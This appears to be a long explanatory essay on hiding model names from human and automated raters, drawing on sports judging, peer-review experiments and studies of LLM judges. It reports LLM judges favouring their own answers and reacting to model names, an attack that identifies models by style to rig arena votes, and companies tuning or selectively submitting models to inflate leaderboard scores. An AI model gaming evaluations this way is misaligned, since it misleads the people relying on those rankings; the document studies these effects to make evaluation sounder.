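An umpire who can't see clearly where the ball crossed the plate could reasonably take into account that the pitcher usually throws strikes. For an accurate pitcher, that umpire would call more balls strikes and miss fewer real strikes. Kim and King found this same pattern, so their results don't by themselves show that umpires were wrong to consider who was pitching. Using the pitcher's reputation makes sense if it reduces total mistakes.

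In 1,000 pitches with the same mix as Kim and King's data, about 330 would be in the zone and 670 outside it. Treating the pitcher as a five-time All-Star rather than someone with no selections would add about 14 false strikes and prevent about 6 missed ones, so umpires would make 8 more mistakes overall. Favouring the star would reduce mistakes only if more than 55% of the pitches the umpire had to call were in the zone, compared with 33% in the full data. Unless stars threw far more strikes than other pitchers, umpires gave too much weight to stars' reputations.

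An evaluator can run the same check on experts who rate AI outputs. Suppose 20 lawyers look for legal errors in 100 answers, and a second team has already identified the errors. Half the lawyers see the models' names. If those lawyers miss more of a famous model's errors but raise fewer false alarms, the evaluator should add up both kinds of mistake. A lower total than the other lawyers' would mean that the name had helped them.

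The evaluator may need to weight mistakes by how much they matter, since missing an invented court case could be far worse than querying a real one. Even if seeing the model's name makes individual lawyers more accurate, averaging their ratings can still count the model's reputation many times.

In skating, no camera can show who deserved the higher mark. But judges who knew a skater identified her elements no more accurately than judges who didn't, so there is little sign that knowing her helped them see the performance better.

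### Instructions, training, criteria and incentives

Telling judges to ignore past performance doesn't reliably work. In two-stage figure skating competitions, first-stage results determine the order in the second stage, so judges can tell roughly how well each skater did before. Courty, in *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, compared skaters whose first-stage results were almost the same but fell on opposite sides of a cut-off in this system. Judges relied on the earlier results despite explicit instructions not to, which biased the rankings, particularly when the order was only a rough guide to past performance. AP voters likewise retained plenty of preseason opinion despite the AP's rule against voting on reputation. Instructions may still reduce the effect, but neither case included a comparison group without them to test this.

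The evidence on training is weaker. Umpires and skating judges are highly trained, and Nahar and colleagues gave all their participants a short introduction to logical fallacies. Labels or reputations affected all three groups, but nobody compared them with untrained people doing the same task. Evaluators can conclude only that training doesn't remove the need to hide names.

Baseball is the best test of incentives. The league installed its cameras partly to monitor umpires and discourage leniency towards certain players. Umpires knew that the league could check every call, but they still favoured stars. The effect was no weaker in front of bigger crowds or at more important moments in a game. However, Kim and King studied only seasons after the cameras arrived, so the monitoring may have reduced a larger bias. Paying for accuracy helped people learn in Phillips and Edwards's experiments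 with coloured chips, where the right answer was known. Paying for accuracy is harder when raters judge whether a story is engaging, because nobody can establish the correct rating.

Written criteria might help if they direct raters to things they can check. In the skating study, reputation affected marks for merit but not deductions for errors. Experiments on automated judges more directly compare overall verdicts with ratings on separate criteria.

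### Automated judges that react to names

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. The same models then chose the best post for each title and scored every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts with no model names, with the true names and with two different sets of false names.

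All three models, including Gemini, tended to favour posts labelled "Claude" and mark down posts labelled "Gemini". The table shows how often Claude chose its own posts as the best of the three.

| Name on Claude's posts | Share of Claude's votes |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Claude | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 54% |
| Gemini | 18% |

Saraf and colleagues report that false names moved votes by up to 50 percentage points, though the largest individual shifts they describe are about 40 to 42 points. Scores on the separate criteria moved by at most 12 points. They conclude that overall preferences are more vulnerable to bias than detailed scores.

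The gap between 50 and 12 exaggerates the benefit of using criteria, because only one post can win each vote. Suppose three posts are equally good, and a judge's score for each varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points. A name that adds 5 points to one post's score would raise its chance of winning from 33% to 63%. The same bias would look like a 5-point effect in the scores and a 30-percentage-point effect in the votes. If the evaluator later used the scores to rank the posts, the favoured post would win just as often.

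The experiment was also small. The researchers don't report significance tests or how many times each judge voted on a title, and repeated votes on the same ten titles add little independent evidence. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because one name helped posts and another hurt them consistently across all three judges. But these models are well over a year old, and newer ones may have different preferences.

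In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics, then rated how much they agreed with each one. They rated the statements with no author given and under nine descriptions of the author, including "a person", "a person from China" and the names of the four models. With no author given, average agreement was above 90%. Describing the author as Chinese lowered agreement for all four models, by 6 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points and that of Grok 2, made by xAI, by 14. Naming an AI model as the author generally had a smaller effect.

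One of DeepSeek's explanations shows how a label can change what a judge assesses. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was labelled "a person", and 0% when the author was labelled "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The score therefore depended on whether the opinion suited the author as well as on whether the argument was sound. A judge could similarly mark down a small company's answer because it seemed too good to be that company's work.

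In *Label Effects*, Sun and colleagues gave eight language models the same task as their human participants. All eight rated the same answers as more trustworthy when they were labeled as human than when they were labeled as AI, and most of the differences were statistically significant. In six open models, the researchers also measured more attention per word to the label than to the answer. But a meaningless placeholder received even more attention than the real labels, so attention to a label is poor evidence that it changed the rating.

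Nahar and colleagues got a different result when they gave their news comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels had a small overall effect, but no two labels differed significantly, and the models' ability to tell flawed comments from sound ones didn't depend on the label. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also among the judges in *Label Effects*, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement. The question probably matters too, because who wrote a health answer is arguably relevant to how far to trust it, but irrelevant to whether an argument is logical. An evaluator who wants a judge to ignore the source should ask about a property of the text, such as whether its claims are correct, rather than how trustworthy it is.

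### Automated judges that prefer their own writing

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested for a different bias, self-preference. They had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer, which holds the quality of the answer fixed.

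Every model favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The largest effect was 2.94 places, for GPT-5.6 Sol, which placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7. The smallest was 0.32, for Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers were the weakest. The bias appeared even though the prompt told the judges not to work out which model had written an answer.

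Written criteria had little effect on self-preference either. The judges normally scored accuracy, completeness and three other qualities before ranking the answers. When they ranked answers to 100 questions without these criteria, self-preference was 1.26 places, almost the same as with them.

The researchers then repeated the rankings for 200 questions with the models' true names visible. Showing the names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.240 places to about 1.15 (a change of −0.094, 95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040).

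Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so some models may have been right to prefer their own. But all eight ranked their own work higher than everyone else did, and they can't all be right where they disagree about the same answers. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the models prefer a familiar style or certain kinds of evidence.

### Why both findings can be true

A judge can react to a name, prefer its own writing style, or both. Ansari and colleagues' measure is designed to detect self-preference, and it can miss a reaction to names if all the judges share that reaction.

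Let $Q$ be the rank that other judges would give an answer with the names hidden, where a lower rank is better. When the names are visible, suppose that every judge moves the answer up by $L$ places because of its maker's reputation. The model that wrote it also moves it up by $s$ places because it prefers its own style, and by another $t$ places if it favours its own name. Then

$$\text{other judges' rank} = Q - L$$

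$$\text{own rank} = Q - L - s - t$$

$$\text{self-preference} = (Q - L) - (Q - L - s - t) = s + t$$

The shared effect of the name, $L$, cancels out. For example, if the name "Claude" moved an answer up two places with every judge, self-preference would stay the same. With names hidden, self-preference is $s$, or 1.240 places. The change of −0.094 therefore estimates $t$, the judges' extra response to their own names. This simple version ignores the limits of a ranking, where an answer that is already first can't move up.

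Saraf and colleagues' results show that this can happen. Without names, Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes, while the other two models gave them between 7% and 12%. With true names, Gemini gave its own posts 11%, and the other models gave them 0% and 1%. Gemini's self-preference appeared to fall, because the gap between it and the other judges shrank from about 36 points to about 11. But showing the names reduced the share of votes that Gemini's posts received from all three judges.

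A researcher could use the rankings that Ansari and colleagues collected to check whether something similar happened with the medical answers, by comparing how judges ranked each answer with and without a name attached and excluding each model's rankings of its own work. Swapping the names would be a stronger test, because it would separate the effect of the name itself from the effect of a name that fits the writing.

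The two biases also have different remedies. Hiding names removes only $L$ and $t$, and using a judge from another company removes only $s$ and $t$, so an evaluator who uses automated judges should do both. If several models judge one another, the evaluator should discard each model's ranking of its own answers. In Ansari and colleagues' combined results, GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, with average ranks of 4.30 and 4.39. Without the models' rankings of their own answers, the averages would be about 4.67 and 4.47, and Sonnet would finish ahead.

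### Matching raters to the work

Crowd workers suit questions that most careful readers can answer, such as which of two stories is more engaging. They are cheap enough that an evaluator can collect hundreds of opinions, but adding workers doesn't remove a bias they share. Evaluators should therefore hide model names from them unless they want to learn how customers react to a branded product.

Experts are worth their higher price when other people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. If a specialist charges $150 an hour, a ten-minute rating costs $25, about 16 times what it would cost at the crowd workers' rate. An evaluator can save money by having experts check only a random sample of outputs and any others that raters disagree on. The studies of umpires and skating judges give no reason to think that experts can safely see the names.

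Automated judges suit work that would take people too long. Ansari and colleagues collected 13,760 rankings of eight answers or conversations each, which would take a doctor about 46 working weeks at one minute per item. Automated judges are also easier to test for label effects, because a model can rate the same output under every name without earlier ratings affecting later ones, provided each rating starts a new session. The evaluator can run that test before using the judge and repeat it whenever the model changes. However, hiding names won't remove an automated judge's other preferences. In the medical study, answers that were twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, although some of that difference may reflect useful detail.

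### What agreement between raters can't prove

Evaluators often check an automated judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but a shared bias can raise agreement even when neither rater detects a difference in quality. Suppose a person and an automated judge compare pairs of equally good outputs, and each independently chooses the one with the more famous name 80% of the time. They will agree on 68% of the pairs, compared with 50% if they ignored the names and chose at random.

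*Label Effects* found that people and models share a bias toward answers labeled as human. Sun and colleagues cautiously suggest that models may learn to rely on labels from being trained on human preferences. Their experiment didn't test where the models' bias came from, but a model that learned it from people would tend to agree with them because of the label rather than the quality of the answer.

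People may also agree because they have seen the other judgment first. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes experiments in which people who saw a language model's answer before judging for themselves were more likely to adopt it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. Human judges can also influence one another. *Outlier aversion in subjective evaluation* (2007) used scores from the World Figure Skating Championships between 2001 and 2003 to show that judges adjusted their marks to avoid standing out from the panel.

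An evaluator who compares people with an automated judge should collect their ratings separately and hide the models' names from both. If agreement falls when the names are hidden, part of the earlier agreement probably came from the names. If it doesn't fall, both could still favor long answers or a particular company's style. The evaluator has to run a label swap on each, showing the same answers under different names, to find out whether names affect the ratings.

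## Hiding the source and checking that it stays hidden

Blinding means keeping the source of an output from raters until they have recorded their ratings. This requires more than deleting the model's name, because raters can also learn the source from the layout, the answer itself or a name they saw earlier.

### A blinding procedure

The evaluator first removes names, logos and version numbers, including any in file names or document properties. They then show every output in the same plain interface, with the same font, column width and loading speed. Loading speed matters because someone who uses a fast chatbot every day may recognise it by how quickly its answers appear.

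Each output also needs a new alias. If "Model A" is the same model for fifty prompts, it will gain a reputation during the evaluation, and raters will carry their opinion of it from one prompt to the next. An answer that reveals its source, for example by mentioning Google, would also reveal the source of the other forty-nine. Randomizing labels and positions for every prompt prevents both problems. Staff who answer raters' questions shouldn't know the sources either, because they could accidentally reveal the sources to raters.

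The software should lock each rating before it shows any names. If raters can revise their ratings after the reveal, the evaluator should keep both versions and analyse the first. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) studied a computer science conference where reviewers scored papers without knowing the authors, then saw the names and could change their scores. They changed only 32 of the 451 scores analysed, and the changes were almost unrelated to the ranking of the authors' institutions. Names apparently had little influence once reviewers had committed to a score, although the reviewers knew that the organisers would study any changes, which may have discouraged them from making any.

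The evaluator should discard any rating that a person gave after learning the source, including when the answer contained the model's name. Software can search the outputs for company and model names before anyone reads them. Dropping the whole prompt for every model is safer than dropping only the answer that contains the name. If one model mentions its maker mainly in refusals, dropping only those answers would remove many of its refusals from its average but keep the other models' refusals in theirs.

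### How Arena hides names

Arena follows most of this procedure. It shows names only after the vote and ranks models using only anonymous votes, as Chiang and colleagues did when the site opened in 2023. After each vote, the site draws new models at random, so visitors can't learn two names and then keep voting on that pair, even if they stay in the same chat.

Companies can also test models on Arena before releasing them. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an unreleased model runs under its own anonymous label, and Arena sends the results privately to the company. If the company later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available.

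Arena's FAQ doesn't explain what happens to a vote if a model names itself. Another possible weakness is that Arena reveals the models' names right after each vote, so a visitor who votes several hundred times could learn which writing habits go with which company. The reveal shows volunteers which model they preferred, which may be part of why they come back. An evaluator who pays raters can keep the names hidden until the project ends.

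### What hiding names changed in peer review

Some of the best evidence on blinding comes from peer review of scientific papers. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared the two systems at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided 242 reviewers into two equal groups and let only one group see the authors' names and institutions. They assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group, though 47 papers received only three reviews.

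The researchers used the double-blind reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality. Among papers of equal measured quality, the odds of a positive single-blind review were 1.63 times as high if a paper had a famous author and 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university. They were 2.10 times as high if an author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.4. Multiplying the odds by 2.10 would raise a 25% chance of a positive review to 41%.

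These figures may overstate the effect of the names. Scores from two double-blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so they were an imperfect measure of quality. If papers from top companies were better than those scores suggested, single-blind reviewers could have favoured them for their quality, and the effect would have been wrongly attributed to the company's name. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who could see names bid for about 22% fewer papers and favoured those from top universities and companies, so the two groups may not have been equally interested in the papers they received. Shah notes that other researchers have published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

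Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided both problems by giving every reviewer the same paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had written it together. The experimenters could therefore show either name alone without a false label. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 did.

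The cleanest comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author. They learned the name, if any, only when they opened the paper.

| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points, and Inoua's raised it by about 17. Smith's name also led to more favorable answers to all six of the journal's specific questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Asking about separate qualities therefore didn't stop the name from affecting the ratings, just as written criteria did little to reduce self-preference in automated judges.

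AI company names may affect ratings much less than the author names did in this experiment. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, a far wider gap in standing than the one between OpenAI and Google. The experiment also used only one paper. Hiding names probably matters most when a leading AI company is compared with an unknown start-up, since that gap is closer to the one between Smith and Inoua.

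Both experiments also give reason not to let raters choose what to rate by name. When Huber and colleagues put Inoua's name in the invitation, the people who agreed to review were milder, which partly offset the penalty for an unknown author. Staff who volunteer to test an obscure model may also be milder towards it.

#### Whether blinding makes ratings less reliable

Hiding names can make raters agree less. Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes research in which reviewers disagreed significantly more when they couldn't see the authors' names. In that research, blinding also reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped.

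Some of the agreement between raters before blinding may have come from a shared bias towards famous authors, so lower agreement afterwards doesn't necessarily mean worse ratings. But blinding may then require more raters for the same precision. If hiding the names reduces the correlation between two raters from 0.45 to 0.38, an evaluator would need about four raters per output to get an average as consistent as three gave before. Removing a shared bias is usually worth the extra raters.

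### Recognising a model by its style

A model's wording and layout can reveal the source even after its name is removed. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people could rig arena votes, showed that an attacker could identify the model behind a reply with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers worked with the arena's developers on defences, including requiring people to log in.

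Language models can now do something similar without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and op-eds written by 34 models from 11 companies, and asked other models who had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, it was right at most 35% of the time. The models usually attributed texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Chat replies may be easier or harder to identify, but an evaluator can't assume that removing names will hide the source from an automated judge.

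Neither result shows that ordinary voters recognise models. A classifier only has to name the source and can draw on a huge number of examples, while an arena visitor wants to know which answer is better and may have used only one or two of the models.

#### How often human reviewers identify authors

In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers of anonymized papers at three computer science conferences to name an author if they thought they knew one. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess, mostly because the reviewer made no guess. When reviewers did guess, they were right about at least one author 72% to 85% of the time. Experts on a paper's topic guessed more often than other reviewers but were generally no more accurate.

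People who rate AI outputs could be better or worse at guessing the source than reviewers are. They have fewer candidates to choose from, because an answer from a popular chatbot probably comes from one of a handful of companies, while a paper could have thousands of possible authors. But they also have fewer clues. Reviewers often relied on a paper's topic or its references to earlier work, whereas raters who compare answers to the same prompt can't use the topic and have to rely on style and quality.

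Raters can also guess the source wrongly. Several committee members told the conferences' organisers that they had been sure a colleague wrote a paper, then found out they were mistaken. A rater who mistakes Kimi's answer for Claude's could give Kimi the benefit of Claude's reputation. Whether the guess is right or wrong, the rater's opinion of a company still affects the score, even though the names are hidden.

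### Asking raters to guess

An evaluator can check the blinding by asking raters which company they think wrote the output and how sure they are. The question should come after each rating is locked and before any source is revealed. Clinical trial researchers ask patients or doctors a similar question and summarise the answers in a blinding index.

Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, proposed the easiest version to interpret. Let $p_A$ be the share of company A's outputs that raters attribute to A, and $p_B$ the share of company B's outputs that they also attribute to A. The index is

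$$\text{blinding index} = p_A - p_B$$

An index of 0 means that raters attribute outputs to A equally often whoever wrote them. An index of 1 means that they always identify the source correctly. Suppose raters assess 100 outputs from each company and guess as follows:

| | Guessed A | Guessed B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by A's model | 70 | 30 |
| Written by B's model | 50 | 50 |

The index is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. If each rating comes from a different person, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.06 to 0.33, so raters did better than chance.

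#### How much bias is left

The index also gives a rough estimate of the bias that remains. Suppose that raters score an output $L$ points higher when they believe A wrote it than when they believe B did. A's outputs gain $0.7L$ on average and B's gain $0.5L$, so A has an undeserved lead of

$$(p_A - p_B)\,L = 0.2L$$

If the names changed ratings by 6 points in a label swap, about 1.2 points of bias remain. The true figure may be lower, because a vague suspicion probably affects a rating less than a printed name does. An evaluator who finds a 5-point gap between the two models can be fairly confident that recognition didn't create it, but much less confident about a 1-point gap.

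Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) note in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* that nobody has yet set a threshold for an acceptable score on the simple index. An evaluator who knows the size of the label effect can instead use the calculation above to check whether the remaining bias could change the ranking.

#### Why the share of correct guesses can mislead

In one acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues examined, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, but 19 of the 21 who received the fake treatment also thought theirs was real. The simple index is only 0.10, although the first group's guesses alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely. Similarly, raters who have heard of only one chatbot, ChatGPT, might attribute every answer to it, and they would be right about all of ChatGPT's answers without recognising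 any of them.

An older measure, the James index, counts "I don't know" as the best answer for blinding. The choice of index can affect the conclusion, as it did in a trial where cardiologists guessed whether an AI system or a human technician had made the initial reading of a scan. More than 40% of their answers were "I don't know", and the James index was 0.68, above the usual cutoff of 0.5 for successful blinding. But when they did guess, the cardiologists chose AI for 57% of the AI system's readings and 42% of the technicians', so the simple index was 0.14.

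Petroff and colleagues recommend not offering "I don't know", because its use depends heavily on how staff ask the question. In their heart trial, 29% of patients chose it at one hospital and 72% at another. But some people may skip the question if they don't have that option. Asking for a guess and a level of confidence lets raters answer while admitting that they are guessing.

Raters' confidence can also show which outputs they recognize. Suppose raters were fairly sure of their guesses for 40 of the 100 outputs from each company, and attributed 32 of A's and 12 of B's to A. The index for these outputs is 0.50. For the other 60 from each company, they attributed 38 of A's and 38 of B's to A, so the index is zero. The evaluator could then read the 80 outputs that raters felt sure about and look for a catchphrase or layout that revealed the source.

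Petroff and colleagues see no easy way to extend their index to more than two groups. An evaluator comparing several companies can calculate one index for each, based on how often raters name that company when the output is its own and how often they name it when the output is another company's. Asking raters to guess the source may make them think about it when they read the next output. To limit this, the evaluator can ask only a random half of the raters for guesses, then check whether the two halves give similar ratings.

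### When a correct guess follows from quality

A high index doesn't prove that raters recognised a style. Suppose they believe company A makes the best models, and so guess A whenever they read a good answer. If 70 of A's answers and 50 of B's are good, the results will match the table above. The index will be 0.20 even though the raters didn't recognise either company's style, and their guesses followed from their ratings instead of influencing them.

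Clinical trials have the same problem, because patients who feel better may conclude that they received the real drug. Petroff and colleagues therefore recommend asking patients to guess which treatment they received soon after they receive it, before it has had time to work. People rating AI outputs can't guess that early, since they see an output's quality as soon as they read it.

Le Goues and colleagues may have seen this pattern in peer review. At PLDI, one of the conferences they studied, the committee accepted 7% of papers whose authors no reviewer tried to guess, 22% of those with at least one correct guess and 25% of those with only wrong guesses. Good papers may have made reviewers think of well-known researchers, or reviewers may have been more generous to papers they believed, rightly or wrongly, a well-known researcher had written. At ASE, another of the conferences, acceptance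 rates hardly differed between the three groups.

To separate recognition from quality, the evaluator can group outputs by the scores that other raters gave them and calculate the index within each group. If raters attribute answers to A only because they are good, they will do so equally often for good answers from A and B, and the index within each group will be close to zero. If they recognise A's style, the index will stay well above zero. The scores have to come from other raters because a rater's own score may already reflect a belief about the source. With only a few scores per output, outputs in the same group will still differ somewhat in quality.

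### Masking style, and what it removes

If raters can recognise a model, an evaluator can try to make the outputs look more alike. The evaluator can easily remove bold type, bullet points and emojis, and ask every model for answers of similar length. A test of two OpenAI models in August 2025 shows how this works and what drawbacks it can have.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, many users complained that the new model was cold. An anonymous developer built a website where people could compare the two models blind, according to VentureBeat. Visitors chose the better answer in 5, 10 or 20 pairs and then saw which model they had preferred. The developer told both models to write short answers without formatting, "because else its too easy to see which one is which". A slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, but there was no overall count,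 and people who post their results may differ from those who don't.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, left the formatting in place and got a different result. Its 490 paid raters held 850 conversations on personal subjects such as life advice and venting. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and rated 9% as ties. Surge calls this a clear preference for GPT-4o, but if every conversation were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time.

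The formatting might help explain why the results differed. Surge's raters praised GPT-4o's emojis and human-like phrasing, and the website's instructions would have removed at least some of that appeal. But the two tests also used different people, prompts and answer lengths, so their results can't show how much the formatting mattered.

Neither test isolates a label effect, because nobody rated the same answers with the names showing. Even if blind raters had strongly preferred GPT-5, that wouldn't prove that its name or the controversy had turned users against it. The people who complained had used both models for their own purposes, often in long conversations, and may have felt the loss of qualities that don't show in a short, unformatted answer. Swapping the labels on a fixed set of answers would settle the question.

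How much to mask depends on the purpose of the rating. An evaluator checking whether tax advice is correct can remove the layout without losing anything relevant, but tone and emojis are part of the product when the evaluator wants to know which chatbot people would enjoy using. One solution is to have different raters judge masked and original versions of the same outputs. If both groups rank the models in the same order, style probably isn't deciding the result. A different order would show that style matters, but not whether raters liked the style itself or recognised the company behind it.

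Having another model rewrite every answer would hide more, but it could introduce errors or remove good phrasing, and the raters would partly be judging the rewriter. It may still not hide the source completely, since Desai and colleagues found that rewriting human texts with AI only partly prevented models from identifying the authors. Arena instead keeps the original formatting and adjusts statistically for some style features.

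### Products that are hard to blind

With some products, hiding the source would remove much of what people are supposed to judge. Regular users of a voice assistant, for example, may recognize its voice within seconds. An evaluator could have one synthetic voice read out every assistant's answers. This works for testing what the assistants say, but raters couldn't judge the original voices or how well each assistant handles pauses and interruptions. To test the conversation as a whole, the evaluator has to use the real voices and should record beforehand what raters think of each company.

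Agents that work on a task for hours or days are also difficult to disguise. A programmer sees the agent's menus, its progress messages and the notes it leaves in the code, and may have to log in to the company's website. For shorter tasks, an evaluator can run every model in the same software and hide the names. Arena now includes agents in its comparisons, and in October 2026 it began counting image battles from its agent mode in its image ranking, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. But using the same software for every model means the evaluator is testing the models rather than the products companies sell, which often come with their own tools and instructions.

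When users can't be blinded, someone else can judge the results without knowing the source. Medical researchers do this when patients are bound to know which treatment they had. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe a Swiss trial of spinal therapy that checked whether the staff assessing patients could tell who had received the real treatment. A week after patients entered the trial, 64 of the assessors' 80 answers were "I don't know".

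An evaluator could similarly assign programmers at random to one of two agents for a week, then ask other programmers to review the finished code with all traces of the agent removed. The reviewers' scores would show which agent helped people produce better code. Reputation could still affect these scores, because a programmer who trusts a famous agent may check its work less carefully and leave errors in the code. The evaluator should separately report the programmers' own opinions of how pleasant the agents were to use, because the programmers would know the agents' names.

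### Distortions that blinding leaves in place

Hiding authors' names removes only the biases that depend on knowing them. *Equity and Fairness of Single- versus Double-Blind Review* describes a field experiment in which 530 submissions each received both single-blind and double-blind review. Single-blind reviewers favoured papers with senior coauthors, but double-blind reviewers were slightly biased against women, even though they couldn't see the names. INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?*, which appears to cover the same experiment, reports that the two systems agreed on fewer than half of the strongest papers. This disagreement doesn't show which system chose better papers, and two panels using the same system might also have disagreed about many of them.

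Companies can also tailor a model to blind voters' tastes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the arena. Arena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such tailoring can affect a model's score even when voters don't know who made it, and anyone who chose the standard version based on the experimental version's score could have been misled.

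In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues, some of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, criticised Arena for letting companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Arena replied that this difference was within the margin of error, that any company could test multiple versions, and that choosing the best of 50 would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest much larger gains, but they report about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that the size of the gain depends on how much they assumed the versions would vary. Chance can easily explain the 17-point gap between the identical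 copies, but this also supports the criticism, because a company that published the higher of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average from luck alone. New votes after a release should remove this gain, so Arena has a good reason to mark early scores as preliminary. The company would still benefit from having chosen the version that Arena voters like best, which Arena defends as a way for companies to find their best models.

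## Controlling the order of outputs and the drift of standards

Raters who never learn a model's name can still form an opinion of it while they work. Their standards can also shift during a session or over several months, so they may score the same output differently depending on when they see it.

### A reputation formed during the session

Suppose a rater scores ten outputs from "Model A", which is the same model throughout. The first output deserves 80 and the other nine deserve 60. For each new output, the rater puts a weight of 0.8 on what it deserves and 0.2 on the average score Model A has received so far. The second output therefore gets

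$$0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 80 = 64$$

and the tenth still gets 60.7. Model A's average is 63.4, when it should be 62. If the good output had come last, the average would have been 61.6. The order alone can therefore change the result by 1.8 points, and adding raters won't correct this if they all see the outputs in the same order.

An impression probably has more influence if it comes before the answer than after it. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw an anchor number either before or after the information they needed to estimate a quantity. Their estimates covered 51% of the distance from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came afterwards.

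Memory may also bias ratings. Diane Ste-Marie, who worked on the study of skating judges, asked 15 gymnastics judges whether each clip in a video contained an error of form. She then showed them a second video in which some of the same moves appeared with different form. According to Journal of Young Investigators' *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"* (2017), Ste-Marie suggests that memory bias helps explain why gymnasts with a good reputation get generous scores. A rater who remembers Model A inventing a court case might distrust its next citation, even if that one is correct.

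Raters who write their own prompts can also prompt a model differently once it has impressed them. In Haar's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (2004), participants played the teacher in a simulated exam and asked harder questions of students they expected to do well. The effect was stronger at the start of the exam than at the end, when participants had heard more of the answers. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompts in advance and giving every model the same ones.

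### Why later contestants often score higher

Order can matter even when every performance comes from a different person. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that marks rose with order of appearance in the Eurovision Song Contest and in the World and European figure skating championships. Eurovision juries used to give all their marks at the end of the show, then switched to marking each song as they heard it. Later acts did better under both systems.

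A newspaper report quoted in Dean's *Important Eurovision research* put the first act's chance of winning at 6% and the last act's at 13%, based on contests from 1957 to 2003. Over 47 contests, that is about three wins for the first act and six for the last, so the rise in average marks is much better evidence than the doubled chance of winning.

According to Marris's *Compete last, finish first* (2005), Bruine de Bruin's explanation is that judges look for what is new in each performer. In a strong field, the new features are mostly good, so later performers seem better. The decision scientist Dan Ariely replied that scores could fall over a sequence when faults are more noticeable than strengths. Faults are more noticeable when people check AI answers for errors, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that later outputs will be rated higher.

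*Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* instead proposes that judges avoid extreme marks until they have learned how the performances fit the scale, so they rate excellent early performances too low and terrible ones too high. An evaluator can reduce this by having each rater first score a few practice outputs, ranging from very bad to very good, and discarding those ratings.

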